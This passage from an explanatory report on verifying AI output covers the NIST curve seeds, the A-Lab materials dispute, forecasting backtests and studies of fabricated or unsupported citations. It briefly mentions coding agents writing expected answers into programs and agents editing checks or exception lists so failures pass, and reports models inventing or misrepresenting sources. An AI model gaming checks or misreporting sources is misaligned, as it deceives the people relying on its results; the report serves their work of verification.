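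A second person independently classified ten of the systems and agreed with the first on 90% of judgements about released materials. They agreed on only 60% of judgements about whether a system disclosed its selection method and 50% about how autonomous it was. The second person read only abstracts, which often leave out such details, so the low agreement does not show that the original classifications were wrong. The contrast between code and logs looks solid. The finding that outside measurement had validated only one closed loop, CAMEO's, is less secure because it depends partly on the judgements of autonomy.

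### Discarded attempts and missing transcripts

If a company announces that its model has solved three open problems, readers can't tell how well the model did unless the company also reports the failures. Solving three of four problems would be far more impressive than solving three of 3,000.

Mossel (2026), in *The Refutability Gap*, argues that claims about AI making discoveries often fail Popper's requirement that a scientific claim be open to refutation. He gives several reasons:

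- Nobody outside the company can search the training data, so the model may have found the "discovery" there.
- Companies keep updating their models, so even the original team may be unable to repeat the experiment.
- Without the transcripts, readers can't tell how much of the idea came from the people writing the prompts.
- Researchers seldom report failed attempts, or what the same people could have achieved without AI.

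Mossel's main example is a study in which Google DeepMind and Terence Tao applied AlphaEvolve to 67 research problems. AlphaEvolve uses a language model to improve programs over many rounds. Mossel praises the choice of problems and the limited time frame, but he objects that the study reported the final outputs without the full history of prompts and failures or the total computing used. Readers therefore can't tell how much people steered the search.

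Mossel wants four things made public before anyone accepts a discovery attributed to AI as scientifically valid: the training code, a searchable copy of the training data, the model itself, and the full log of prompts and responses. That is more than readers need to establish whether the result is true. Anyone can confirm the Jacobian counterexample by calculation, and it would be just as correct if a person had suggested every step or the model had tried a million times. For the result itself, machine-checked proofs also resolve his worry about updates. A proof file stays the same when the company withdraws the model, and readers can recheck it years later with the version of Lean it was written for.

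Two changes to a published theorem only partly answer the worry about novelty. The published version of the result that Lu and colleagues formalised required a number k to be at least md, where m is the number of variables in certain polynomials and d limits their degree. The formal proof needed k to be at least 400md. A later round of work also improved an exponent in the theorem's error bound from 1/40,000 to 1/8,192. The agents can't have copied these changes from the published proof, because it lacks them. The changes could still have come from another source in the training data, although that seems unlikely for such specific corrections.

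Mossel's remaining objections stand. A Lean proof doesn't show how many other theorems the model failed to prove, who had the key idea, or whether mathematicians would have found it as quickly on their own. Lu and colleagues' public history helps show who had the key idea. It includes 25 notes on apparent discrepancies with the paper, which people had to resolve, and more than 21,000 review comments and reports. But someone who reads only the finished proof learns that the theorem is true and very little about how the model will do on the next one.

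### Records to ask for

Anyone who can rerun a check on the final output, using a clean copy of the check, should do that first. When rerunning is impossible or too expensive, these are the records to request:

1. The version of the check, and the version of the output it examined. Both should match what the user received.
2. The raw output, straight from the tool that ran the check. A model's summary is not a substitute, and neither is a log that the model could have edited.
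3. The number of attempts, including those that someone abandoned or restarted.
4. The failures, with the reason for each. If there were none in a long project, ask for evidence that the check can fail, such as its result on a planted error.
5. What changed after each failure. The answer may be the output, the check, the instructions to the model, or nothing except another run.
6. Who could edit the check or its settings, including AI agents, and a history of the edits they made. Lists of exceptions deserve particular attention, since adding one line to such a list can turn a failure into a pass.

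## Check against experiments, measurements and later events

A persuasive explanation can sway an LLM judge or a human reviewer, but it has no effect on an instrument. A bathroom scale shows the same weight however well a model argues that a suitcase is light. A person or program still has to interpret the reading, which is easy for a suitcase's weight but much harder for a graph with dozens of peaks. Whoever or whatever interprets the graph may make the same mistake as the model that made the prediction, so the five steps apply to the instrument and the interpretation together.

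### The origin of the elliptic-curve seeds

Some checks leave almost nothing to interpret. In 2000, NIST published a widely used set of curves for elliptic-curve cryptography, which protects much of the traffic on the web. The curves have the form y² = x³ − 3x + b, where arithmetic uses remainders after division by a large prime. A public number called a seed determines b. The US National Security Agency (NSA) supplied the seeds without explaining where they came from, and some people suspected it of choosing seeds that produced secretly weak curves.

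Jerry Solinas, the NSA employee who generated the seeds, remembered using a joke sentence, something like "Jerry deserves a raise". He thought he had put it through a hash function, which turns any text into a scrambled number of fixed length. Solinas later tried every similar sentence he could think of, but none gave a published seed. In 2023, the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda retold this story in *Announcing the $12k NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty*, which listed five seeds and offered a prize to whoever could explain them.

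In October 2026, Anthropic announced a different explanation, found by a Claude model, in *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins*. The seeds came from drand48, an ordinary random number generator that always produces the same sequence from the same starting number, which in this case was the time on the computer's clock. The procedure tried each successive 20 bytes of output as a seed until one gave a valid curve.

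In *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, Valsorda (2026) says he wrote his own version of the procedure to verify the claim. If drand48 starts from 01:52:34 UTC on 16 August 1997, for example, the 1,842nd piece is the published seed of P-256, one of the most widely used curves.

How likely is a wrong explanation to pass this check? Each published seed has 40 hexadecimal digits of 4 bits each, which makes 160 bits. If an explanation is wrong, its output has nothing to do with the seeds, so one attempt matches a particular seed with a probability of 2⁻¹⁶⁰, or about 7 × 10⁻⁴⁹. A search makes many attempts, so the calculation has to allow for them:

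- 1997 and 1998 contain about 63 million seconds, or 2²⁶ possible starting times.
- Each starting time gives up to about 8,000 pieces, or 2¹³.
- Suppose the search also went through a billion wrong procedures, or 2³⁰, each with as many starting times and pieces.

That makes 2⁶⁹ attempts, and the chance that any of them matches the seed by luck is at most

2⁶⁹ × 2⁻¹⁶⁰ = 2⁻⁹¹

which is less than one in 10²⁷. This is the chance of matching a single seed, and the procedure reproduces ten published seeds from six starting times. Few checks have a false-pass rate that anyone can calculate so easily.

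A program could pass by storing the published seeds and printing them, much as some coding agents write the expected answers into their programs. Valsorda's version rules this out because a nine-digit clock time is far too short to contain a 160-bit seed.

The match shows where the seeds came from, but it takes a further argument to show that the curves have no backdoor, which is the claim most people care about. Valsorda supposes that the NSA could have picked any second in those two years and any of the first 16 usable candidates after it, which gives about 2³⁰ choices. The best-known proposal for hiding a weakness in the seeds needed about 2⁷⁰ choices, so the discovery rules it out. With 2³⁰ choices, the NSA could have aimed only for a kind of weakness that affects at least about one curve in a billion, and Valsorda thinks it implausible that researchers would have missed such a common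 weakness for 25 years.

In *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves*, Cook (2026) concludes that Solinas chose the seeds in good faith. This is very likely, although the procedure yields about twice as many usable seeds as NIST and an earlier standard published, and nobody knows why the others were left out. Valsorda allowed for 16 candidates per starting time to account for the omitted seeds.

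### A-Lab's new compounds

A dispute about A-Lab, an automated laboratory at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, was mainly about how to interpret its measurements. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) originally reported that the lab had made 41 new compounds out of 58 attempted in 17 days. Calculations had predicted that the target compounds would be stable. Robots mixed and heated powders, then measured the products by X-ray diffraction. A crystal scatters X-rays at angles that depend on how its atoms are arranged, which produces a pattern of peaks.

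Two machine-learning models used the peaks in each powder's diffraction pattern to estimate what the powder contained. A program then confirmed the estimate by Rietveld refinement, which calculates the pattern a proposed structure would produce and adjusts the structure's details until that pattern matches the measured one as closely as possible.

Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, re-examined the patterns and concluded that A-Lab had made no new materials. They found at least one of four faults in 35 of the 36 products that A-Lab had classed as full successes:

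- In 18, the calculated pattern fitted the measured one very poorly, often missing strong peaks.
- In 8, the structure that A-Lab fitted to the data was not the one it had set out to make.
- In 24, nothing showed that the atoms had arranged themselves in the predicted order.
- In 3, the compound was real but other scientists had already reported it.

The third fault affected Mg₃NiO₄, a target that was supposed to have magnesium and nickel atoms in separate, regular positions. Chemists already knew of materials in which the two elements share the same positions at random, which is called compositional disorder. The ordered version should produce an extra peak near 21.1° in the X-ray pattern. The measured pattern had no such peak, which was clear evidence that the target had not been made. But A-Lab's team had fitted a disordered structure to the data and counted the synthesis as a success.

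With other targets, the X-rays could not have shown that A-Lab had made the wrong material. One target, a compound of tin, antimony, lead and oxygen, was an ordered version of a known disordered material. Tin and antimony scatter X-rays so similarly that the two materials have almost identical patterns, and the pattern would have looked right whichever had formed. Leeman and colleagues think A-Lab made the known material, a relative of the pigment Naples yellow.

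The Materials Project, the database that supplied the targets, lists only ordered structures, and A-Lab used the same database to simulate the X-ray patterns it looked for. So although the X-ray measurements were independent of the predictions, the software interpreted them under the same assumption, that the materials were ordered.

Gerbrand Ceder, one of A-Lab's leaders, replied in December 2023 with more data that he said confirmed the compounds. According to Chemistry World (2024), he agreed that a person could interpret the patterns better, but said the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory could do. That is a reasonable defence of the automation, but it doesn't support the claim that the compounds were new.

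A formal correction followed in 2026, according to *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026). In *Author Correction*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues report that they re-analysed the patterns by hand and that outside reviewers assessed the new analysis. They removed one compound that had been in the training data by mistake. Of the other 40 reported successes, they confirmed 36 and found four inconclusive. They explained that "new" had meant new to A-Lab's prediction platform, not necessarily new to science.

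Both sides can be largely right because they are judging different claims:

| Claim | What it requires | Where the evidence stands |
|---|---|---|
| A-Lab made the target or a partly disordered version of it | A pattern that fits only if the target is included | The authors confirm 36 of 57 |
| The predicted ordered structure formed | Signs of order, such as extra peaks | The critics find none in 24 of the 36 products they counted as full successes |
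| The compound was new to science | A search of earlier work, including disordered materials | The authors no longer claim this |

(The two 36s are different lists. The critics' list includes the compound that the authors later removed.)

The paper's figures also give a rough false-pass rate for the automated reading, under the paper's looser definition of success. Seventeen targets were never made, and four were inconclusive. The software's false-pass rate was 19% (4 of 21 failures) if none of those four was made, and zero if all of them were. A-Lab tried 353 recipes on 57 targets, about six for each, so each target had several chances of a false pass.

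The correction changed the article's abstract, but the copy on PubMed Central, a public archive of research papers, still has a one-sentence summary with the old claim that A-Lab produced 41 novel compounds.

People now review the software's readings in at least some A-Lab work. For *Predicting solid-state reaction onset temperatures from high-throughput pairwise synthesis* (2026), Fei and colleagues ran 1,035 reactions there. A program interpreted the X-ray patterns, and human experts then evaluated its results. The researchers excluded nine samples because the analysis was poor.

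### A stricter test, and CAMEO

Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues (2026), in *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions*, tried to make 34 compounds that large databases list as stable or nearly so. They counted a prediction as successful only if the predicted ordered structure formed and nobody had reported the compound before. Three compounds clearly met this standard. In ten others, elements that the prediction placed at separate positions were mixed across them. For example, the predicted structure of a compound of hafnium, molybdenum and iridium should produce a diffraction peak at 23.6°, but the measured pattern had no peak there.

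Even this standard was slightly generous, because the databases sometimes predict different structures for the same compound, and Di Gianluca and colleagues accepted a match with the structure that any database listed as the most stable. One of the three successes, GdPt₂Ge, formed the structure predicted by one database but not the one predicted by the database they had taken it from.

A failed synthesis is also only limited evidence against a prediction. Di Gianluca and colleagues melted the ingredients together with an electric arc, and a compound that doesn't form that way might form by another method. Predictions can still pass this kind of test. The same paper cites an earlier project by Gautier and colleagues in which 15 of 16 predicted compounds formed in the right structure, though that project was limited to one family of compounds that chemists understand well.

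CAMEO, the materials-science system whose results Ding and colleagues considered physically validated, avoided much of this difficulty because its main claim was about a property that people could measure directly. In 2020 Gilad Kusne of NIST and colleagues used it to search 177 mixtures of germanium, antimony and tellurium for one whose optical properties change as much as possible when it switches between its crystalline and glassy states, as the material in a rewritable disc does. CAMEO chose the next sample after each X-ray measurement, and the search took 19 rounds.

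The search led to a mixture with roughly three times the optical contrast of the standard material, Ge₂Sb₂Te₅. The researchers then built optical switches from both materials, and the new one worked better. This test did not depend on how CAMEO's software interpreted the X-rays, so it would probably have exposed a mistake. Retesting the winner also matters because the best of 177 measurements is likely to be due partly to luck.

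Other claims about AI-designed materials have had the same problem as A-Lab's. Microsoft's MatterGen, a model that proposes crystal structures, suggested TaCr₂O₆ as a new compound, and researchers then made a disordered form of it. Di Gianluca and colleagues point out that chemists had made this form in 1971. *Continued challenges in high-throughput materials predictions* (2026) argues that the compound was in MatterGen's training data.

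### Forecasts

A later event can be a severe test of a model's forecast, and it needs no laboratory. The outcome does not exist when the model makes the forecast, so the model cannot have learned it in training. If someone records the question and the model's answer at the time, nobody can quietly change them later to fit what happened.

How severe a test is depends on how easily a poor forecaster would pass it. Suppose the answer to 80% of the yes-or-no questions in a collection is "no", because they ask about dramatic changes that usually don't happen. If a model gets 18 of 20 right, someone who answered "no" every time would do at least as well about 21% of the time.

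A single event also says little about a forecast of 70%, since an honest 70% forecast should miss three times in ten. Forecasters therefore score probabilities over many questions. A common measure, the Brier score, is the average of

(forecast probability − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and answering 50% to everything scores 0.25. On the questions above, answering 20% to everything would score 0.8 × 0.2² + 0.2 × 0.8² = 0.16, so a model has to do better than 0.16 to show any skill.

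Waiting for events is slow, so researchers often use backtests instead, asking a model about past events as if they had not happened yet. Daniel Paleka and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, warn that the answers can leak in several ways:

- **Training data.** Developers state a date after which a model should know nothing, but that date isn't always reliable, and the model may have learned about later events.
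- **Search.** Restricting a search engine to pages from before a certain date doesn't reliably work. Someone may have updated an old page, and the ranking of results can reflect what turned out to be important.
- **The choice of questions.** A backtest can include only questions that already have answers. Suppose one written in 2026 asks, "Will this bridge close before 2030?" If the bridge were still open, the question would have no answer yet, so the answer must be yes.

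Even a modest leak of answers can inflate a model's score. If a model can predict 60% of outcomes without leaked answers but has the answers to 30% of the questions, it will score 0.3 × 100% + 0.7 × 60% = 72%.

Paleka and colleagues also describe problems that remain when nothing leaks. A model that can see the odds on a prediction market can do well by copying them, but its score then reflects the market's forecasting skill. And when many questions depend on one event, such as an election, a hundred of them may provide only as much evidence as a few independent ones, so a model can top a ranking by betting boldly on that event and being lucky.

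Live tests such as ForecastBench, which Ezra Karger and colleagues introduced in 2024, avoid leaked answers by using only questions about events that are still in the future when the models answer. However, developers may have replaced a model by the time its results arrive. Short-range questions give quicker results, but a model that predicts next week's share prices well may be poor at predicting a product's sales in three years.

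Anyone who uses a model for forecasts can run a small test by saving each forecast with its date, the exact question and a probability, then comparing it with the outcome. Saving a simple forecast too, such as "the same as last year", provides a baseline for comparison. Asking several models can't replace waiting for the outcome, since their forecasting errors tend to coincide.

### State the failing result in advance

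NIST had published the seeds in 2000, long before anyone proposed the drand48 explanation, so there was little room to argue about whether an explanation reproduced them. A-Lab's team, by contrast, tried disordered structures when an ordered one fitted badly and they suspected disorder was the cause. Trying another structure is normal science, but it changes the claim. If the team had written in advance that a missing peak at 21.1° would mean that ordered Mg₃NiO₄ had not formed, they would have had to report a failure and then make a separate claim about the disordered material.

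Leeman and colleagues object more generally to looking only for evidence that confirms a new material. They want researchers to test whether the same pattern could come from known materials, including leftover ingredients and simpler compounds that might form from them.

Language models can help specify which results would support or refute a hypothesis. In *What Proves You Wrong*, Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) asked four models to propose experiments based on 200 groups of research papers. Each proposal had to name a hypothesis, a small test, a decisive measurement, and the results that would support or refute the hypothesis. An LLM judge compared the proposals in pairs. In a sample of these comparisons, it seldom found one proposal more falsifiable than the other, apparently because nearly all the proposals met the requirement. When the researchers spoiled the refuting result in some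 proposals, the judge preferred the intact version every time.

Nobody ran the proposed experiments, so the study doesn't show that the conditions would have worked in practice. In a separate comparison, requiring proposals to state a result that would refute them made them easier to check but no better. The requirement is still useful, because a model can draft a condition in seconds and a person can then correct it.

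Suppose a model predicts that new insulation will cut a school's heating bill by 15%. Before the work starts, the school could write down:

1. **The measurement.** Gas used from November to February, adjusted for how cold the winter was. The price of gas may change for other reasons, so the bill itself is a poor measure.
2. **The failing result.** A fall of less than 10%.
3. **The inconclusive result.** A fall of between 10% and 13%, which the adjustment for weather may be too rough to distinguish from 15%.
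4. **Other explanations.** A new boiler or shorter opening hours could cut gas use just as much, so the school should record any such changes.
5. **The number of attempts.** One winter counts. If the first is disappointing, the school can measure a second, but it should report both.

It is best to specify the result and leave the method open. Valsorda offered a bounty for the inputs to a hash function because he believed Solinas's story. The winning answer involved no such inputs, but he could still recognise it because he had listed the seeds themselves.

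A failed prediction can also lead to a discovery. One of the compounds that Di Gianluca and colleagues made, YCoSi₃, formed a previously unreported structure instead of the predicted one. Under their definition the prediction failed, but they could still report the new structure as a finding.

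## Check citations and sources

Few people who ask an AI model a question can test the answer with an experiment or wait for later events. What they usually get is a citation, such as a link after a sentence or a reference at the end. Checking a citation involves five separate questions:

1. Does the source exist?
2. Is it the work that the citation describes, with the same title, authors and date?
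3. Does it contain the passage that the answer quotes or paraphrases?
4. Does that passage support the claim?
5. Is the source itself right?

In an invented example, someone asks an assistant whether magnesium tablets help people fall asleep. It says they do and cites a 2021 trial by Harlow and Venn, quoting the sentence "participants taking magnesium fell asleep 17 minutes sooner than before the trial". The paper exists, the authors and year are correct, and the quotation appears word for word on page 6. But according to the next sentence in the paper, participants taking a dummy pill fell asleep 16 minutes sooner. The answer passes the first three questions but fails the fourth, because the quotation gives almost no reason to think that magnesium made the difference.

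An ordinary program can do much of the checking for the first three questions, but the fourth takes judgement. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026), a framework for testing answers to clinical questions, uses a program to confirm that each quotation appears word for word in the source and an LLM judge to decide whether the quotation fully supports the claim. A judge that saw only the quotation about magnesium could easily approve it, because the problem is in the sentence after it.

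Even if the dummy pill had done nothing, the fifth question would remain, because the trial could have been too small or badly run. *When fluency outpaces provenance*, an article on health misinformation, adds that a source should suit the reader's situation. A sound trial in care-home residents may be a poor guide for a student.

### Sources that do not exist

Inventing references is a particular risk when models have to cite from memory. Zhao, Tang and Qian (2026), in *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?*, gave four models 144 academic questions and no access to the web, and collected 17,443 citations. A program looked up each one in two scholarly databases and scored the closest match, rating each part from 0 to 1:

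score = 0.60 × title + 0.20 × authors + 0.15 × year + 0.05 × journal or conference

A citation counted as existing if it scored at least 0.85, as fabricated if it scored below 0.60, and as unresolved in between. This scoring tests the first question and part of the second. A citation with a completely wrong year but everything else correct scores exactly 0.85, so it counts as existing.

Claude Sonnet did best when writing a literature survey, where 47.5% of its citations counted as existing. Asking for recent papers cut Sonnet's rate from 38.1% to 11.9% and GPT-4o's from 23.5% to 1.9%. Almost all of these citations had dates in the requested range, so a date check would have passed them. The researchers looked up 35 of the unresolved citations by hand and judged 16 to be fabricated and only four to be real. These are older models working from memory, so the rates don't apply to current assistants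 that search the web.

In *GHOSTCITE*, Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models for references in 40 areas of computer science, and the models made up between 14% and 95% of them, depending on the model. They also used software to check 2.2 million citations in 56,381 papers published at AI and computer-security venues. The software compared only titles, so it tested only the first question.

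The software flagged 2,530 citations. Sixteen people checked them over about a month and confirmed that 739, in 604 papers, were invalid. So about 70% of the flags led to no confirmed error, although those flags covered fewer than one in a thousand of all the citations. Someone whose software can't find a reference should look for it by hand before accusing the author. The share of papers with an invalid citation was 1.61% in 2025, up from an average of 0.89% over the previous five years.

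The largest study, *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), avoided this problem by estimating the total number of non-existent references instead of judging each one. The researchers searched for the titles of 111 million references from 2.5 million papers. Some searches failed even for papers from before language models were in wide use, because of garbled titles and gaps in the databases. The researchers treated that failure rate as a baseline and counted only the rise above it. Projecting from data up to August, they estimate that the four collections they studied gained 146,932 non-existent references in 2025. In August, the rate ranged from 0.21% of references on bioRxiv, a server for biology papers, to 1.91% on SSRN, which is mainly for social science. This method also tests only the first question, and it can't show whether any particular reference is fake.

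A reference can also point to a real work but get its details wrong. *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5* covers 2,736 references that ChatGPT gave on orthopaedic treatments. ChatGPT made up only 7% of them, but just 49% were correct in every detail. The most common error, in 37% of references, was a wrong PubMed number, which can send a reader to a different paper.

Looking up a title is simpler, but comparing citations from several models also works surprisingly well against fabrication. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) found that keeping only citations that at least three models agreed on raised accuracy from 16.5% to 95.6%. Two models that each invent a title will seldom invent the same one. Kohli's panel of judges had only three labels to choose from, which is probably why it gained far less from agreement.

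Tay, a librarian at Singapore Management University, tested 100 references and found that academic search tools such as Consensus, Undermind and Elicit almost never make up a paper. These tools retrieve real papers and use ordinary code to verify each citation, but they can still cite a real paper for a claim it doesn't support.

### Real sources that do not support the claim

In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) had 14 models search the web and write reports with links. A program followed each link, and an LLM judge decided whether the page was on the right topic and whether it supported the claim. The table shows four of the models.

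| | Link works | Page is on topic | Page supports the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

A linked page can be about the right subject without supporting the claim. Among GPT-5.4's unsupported claims, 88% linked to an on-topic page, assuming that every page that supported a claim was also on topic. Checking only the subject of each page would therefore have caught about one unsupported claim in eight.

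Longer searches left a larger share of claims unsupported. When the researchers raised the limit on tool calls, such as web searches, from 2 to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. The links still worked and the pages were still on topic, so the citations would have looked just as good.

These rates may be somewhat too harsh. When a link came at the end of a passage, the method counted it as a citation for all the uncited sentences before it, although it may have applied only to the last one. The judge also failed any claim it was uncertain about.

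A much larger sample gave a milder figure. In *Verified Misguidance*, Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026) put 11,200 questions from online forums to ten models that search the web. An LLM judge found that 30.6% of the 761,495 citations that could be evaluated distorted their source, which is a failure on the fourth question. They also approached the fifth question by checking whether the type of source suited the subject, and 27.1% of citations failed, as a personal blog cited on a medical question would.

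Models that did well on one of these measures often did badly on the other. GPT-5 chose unsuitable sources only 8.0% of the time but misrepresented its sources 42.3% of the time, while the figures for Claude Haiku were 30.1% and 12.3%. The two faults seem unrelated across individual citations, and if so, about half of all citations have at least one. A source's type is only a rough guide to its accuracy, since a blog can be right and an official page can be out of date.

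Results in medicine vary just as widely. In *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) entered 3,611 health questions into Google in September 2026 and examined its AI Overviews, the summaries above the search results. They estimate that the cited pages supported 56.7% of the statements that had citations. Of all statements, 20.8% were factual claims with no citation. One parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child bumped their head. The overview included advice to keep the child awake, which none of the cited pages recommended.

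ChatGPT did much better in *Comparison of ChatGPT-Generated Patient Information on Testicular Cancer Across Two Assessment Periods* (Ekenci and Altan, 2026), a study by two urologists. They asked it 61 questions in August 2026 and requested references after each one. Of the sources it gave, 86.4% fully supported the claims attached to them and 2.6% did not support them at all. Because 96.9% of the sources were of high quality, some high-quality sources must not have fully supported their claims. The study covers one well-documented disease and counts sources instead of statements, so a statement without a source doesn't lower the score.

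An unsupported claim may still be true. The Miami Herald's *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, a reprinted New York Times article, describes how the AI company Oumi tested 4,326 Google searches. Between October 2025 and February 2026, the share of correct answers rose from 85% to 91%, but the share of correct answers whose links did not fully support them also rose, from 37% to 56%. Google objected that the test questions contained errors and were unlike real searches. Oumi, which develops models for this kind of checking, reports that only 39% of the later overviews were both correct and fully supported.

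The fourth question therefore produces many false alarms when used as a test of truth. Agnoli and colleagues likewise found no relationship between how well an overview's sources supported it and how accurate it was by doctors' criteria. A reader who finds that a citation fails has only the model's claim and needs other evidence, but if the citation passes, the reader can stop relying on the model and ask how far to trust the source.

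### What courts, legal tools and arXiv can catch

Courts have been dealing with invented citations since *Mata v. Avianca*, in which ChatGPT made up the case *Varghese*. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a public database of court decisions about AI-fabricated material. Hicks (2026) reports in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* that it contains more than 2,000 decisions worldwide. Most involve people representing themselves, but over 800 involve licensed lawyers. The database includes only fabrications that someone noticed and a court wrote about, so it can't show how many went unnoticed.

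Hicks was writing for Free Law Project, a non-profit that publishes American court records and offers free tools for checking citations against them. The table matches Hicks's advice to the five questions and adds a row for the second question.

| Error | Question it fails | What can catch it |
|---|---|---|
| The case does not exist | 1 | Citation Lookup, Free Law Project's search tool |
| The citation leads to a different case | 2 | Comparing the names and dates |
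| The case does not support the point | 3 or 4 | Reading the case |
| A later court overturned the case | 5 | A citator, which tracks whether a decision is still good law |

Citation Lookup takes one citation at a time, and developers can use a related service to check a whole brief against more than 18 million citations. The second row matters because a made-up citation can contain a real volume and page number. The page that ChatGPT gave for Varghese belongs to another case, so a lookup by page number finds a real decision, and the different case name is the only sign of the error. Commercial citators require a subscription, and Free Law Project's free one is still in testing.

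Science has a similar gap between fake references and misused ones. In May 2026 arXiv, a server where researchers post papers before peer review, announced a one-year ban for authors whose papers contain "incontrovertible evidence" that they did not check a model's output. According to 404 Media, this evidence includes non-existent references and leftover remarks from the model, such as an offer to make changes. CERN Courier (2026) reports that arXiv finds suspect papers through a detection algorithm and reader complaints. After the ban, some authors will typically have to submit three papers that have already passed peer review before arXiv lifts the restriction.

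A non-existent reference is good evidence of carelessness, because anyone who had tried to open it would have noticed. A list of real references is much weaker evidence of care, because an author can run every title through a lookup tool, delete the fakes and never read the rest. The penalty gives authors a new reason to do this, and it would not fix the failures on the fourth question.

It is too early to know how many fake references the rule will stop. Zhao, Wang and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of non-existent references got past arXiv's moderators before the rule existed. They also followed 2,241 bioRxiv papers with unmatched references into journals, where 85.3% of the non-existent references remained. In Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026), research-integrity experts welcome the ban but warn that arXiv may be unable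 to enforce it at scale.

Fang, Xu and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 peer reviewers for *Rethinking Inline Citation Verification in Scholarly Communication* and found that reviewers check only some citations and treat the task as a low priority. The researchers also read the reviewing guidelines of six major computing conferences, and none explained how to check that a citation supports its claim.

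### Circular sourcing

A citation can pass the first four questions and still only appear to give a claim independent support. This happens in circular sourcing, when a model cites a page that another model wrote or one that repeats a falsehood somebody planted.

In 2024 a team led by Almira Osmanovic Thunström at the University of Gothenburg invented a disease called bixonimania and described it in blog posts and two preprints. Chatbots began repeating it. Sharp recounts in *In the age of AI, we must double down on the skills* that researchers then cited one of the preprints in a peer-reviewed article, which the journal later retracted. The preprint existed and did describe the disease, so only the fifth question could have exposed the problem.

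Planting a falsehood in AI search results takes very little effort. The BBC podcaster Thomas Germain published a blog post that ranked him first among technology journalists at eating hot dogs, based on a championship he had invented. A day later, Google's AI Overview repeated the ranking and cited his victory in it.

Circular sourcing can make even the first question hard to answer. Once a few papers cite the same invented reference, Google Scholar may list it as a work, and Zhao, Wang and colleagues found a growing number of such entries. Their method accepted a title if several papers cited it consistently, so a widely copied fake could have passed. The reader therefore has to find the work itself, because a database listing doesn't prove that it exists.

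People distorted sources by copying citations long before chatbots existed. Fang and colleagues give the example of a short 1980 letter reporting that addiction was rare among hospital patients given narcotics. Other authors have cited it more than 1,700 times, often as evidence that opioids are not addictive. A 2017 analysis found that fewer than a fifth of the citations mentioned that the letter covered only hospital patients. An author who copies such a citation from a recent paper repeats the error.

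The remedy is to trace the claim to its first source. In an example from the New York Times article, Google's AI Overview gave 1987 as the year Bob Marley's home became a museum. It linked to a Facebook post with no opening date, a travel blog with a vague date, and a Wikipedia page that gave both 1986 and 1987. None was a first-hand report. Jamaica's Daily Gleaner had covered the opening the day after it happened, on 11 May 1986.

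To trace a claim in this way:

1. Open the cited page and find out where its author got the claim.
2. Do the same for that source, and carry on until you reach someone who saw, measured or decided the thing in question. For a museum opening that might be a local newspaper, for a drug the original trial, and for a point of law the court's opinion.
3. Compare the claim with the original wording, and look for conditions that have dropped out along the way, such as "hospital patients".
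4. Ask how the first source could have known, and search for any correction, retraction or later ruling.
5. If the claim matters, look for a second first-hand source. Pages that all go back to the Gleaner add nothing to it, but the museum's own records would.

Sometimes a chain of citations ends at a page that gives no source, or loops back to one you have already read. The claim then has no known support, however many pages repeat it. For bixonimania, the chain is short and leads to a preprint. Anyone who opened it would have seen the words "this entire paper is made up" near the beginning, as well as a note thanking a colleague at Starfleet Academy.

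## Decide what to check when time is short

Most people would not have opened the bixonimania preprint. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) had 12 undergraduates judge answers from nine AI systems and recorded how often they hovered over or clicked the references. Both rates stayed below 25% on every system. ChatGPT's references got the most attention, with a hover rate of about 22% and a click rate of about 12%. Satisfaction ratings were still mostly above 4 out of 5. The study was small, and a student can read a reference without moving the mouse. But the researchers had asked the students to assess accuracy, so people without that instruction may well check less.

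People report more checking than this. In *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,503 Americans in May 2025. Of the 890 who gave a usable answer about checking, 75% said they check at least sometimes and 13% said they always do. A quarter mentioned comparing the output with other sources. People who don't check said they trust the model, they use it only for unimportant things, or checking takes away the time they hoped to save.

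In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,000 regular users. Only 39% gave high stakes as a reason to check, and another 11% said they check when something looks wrong. High stakes are the better trigger. Kelley and colleagues worry about checking when something looks wrong, because this habit misses the errors that look fine.

People who can search the web don't always use it to check a chatbot's answers. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six factual questions, a chatbot that was wrong on three of them, and a web search button. Some people checked every answer and others checked none, and the choice depended more on their general trust in chatbots than on the particular answer. Only about 1% of the non-AI pages participants opened came from links the chatbot provided.

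Participants who searched the web more were no more accurate. The researchers had taken the chatbot's wrong answers from common misleading search results, so a quick search could turn up the same wrong answer.

### Aids that help people catch errors

In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) compared three ways to help people check answers. They gave 162 people answers that an AI system had supposedly extracted from articles about endangered animals, and made about 30% of them wrong. One group could open the full article, another saw the three paragraphs that best matched the answer's wording, and a third saw a language model's explanation of the answer. The last three rows of the table are calculated from the study's accuracy and acceptance figures, assuming that exactly 30% of answers were wrong.

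| | Full article | Three passages | Model's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time for a correct judgement | 46 seconds | 33 seconds | 25 seconds |
| Correct judgements | 86% | 83% | 81% |
| Right answers accepted | 91% | 84% | 98% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 26% | 19% | 60% |
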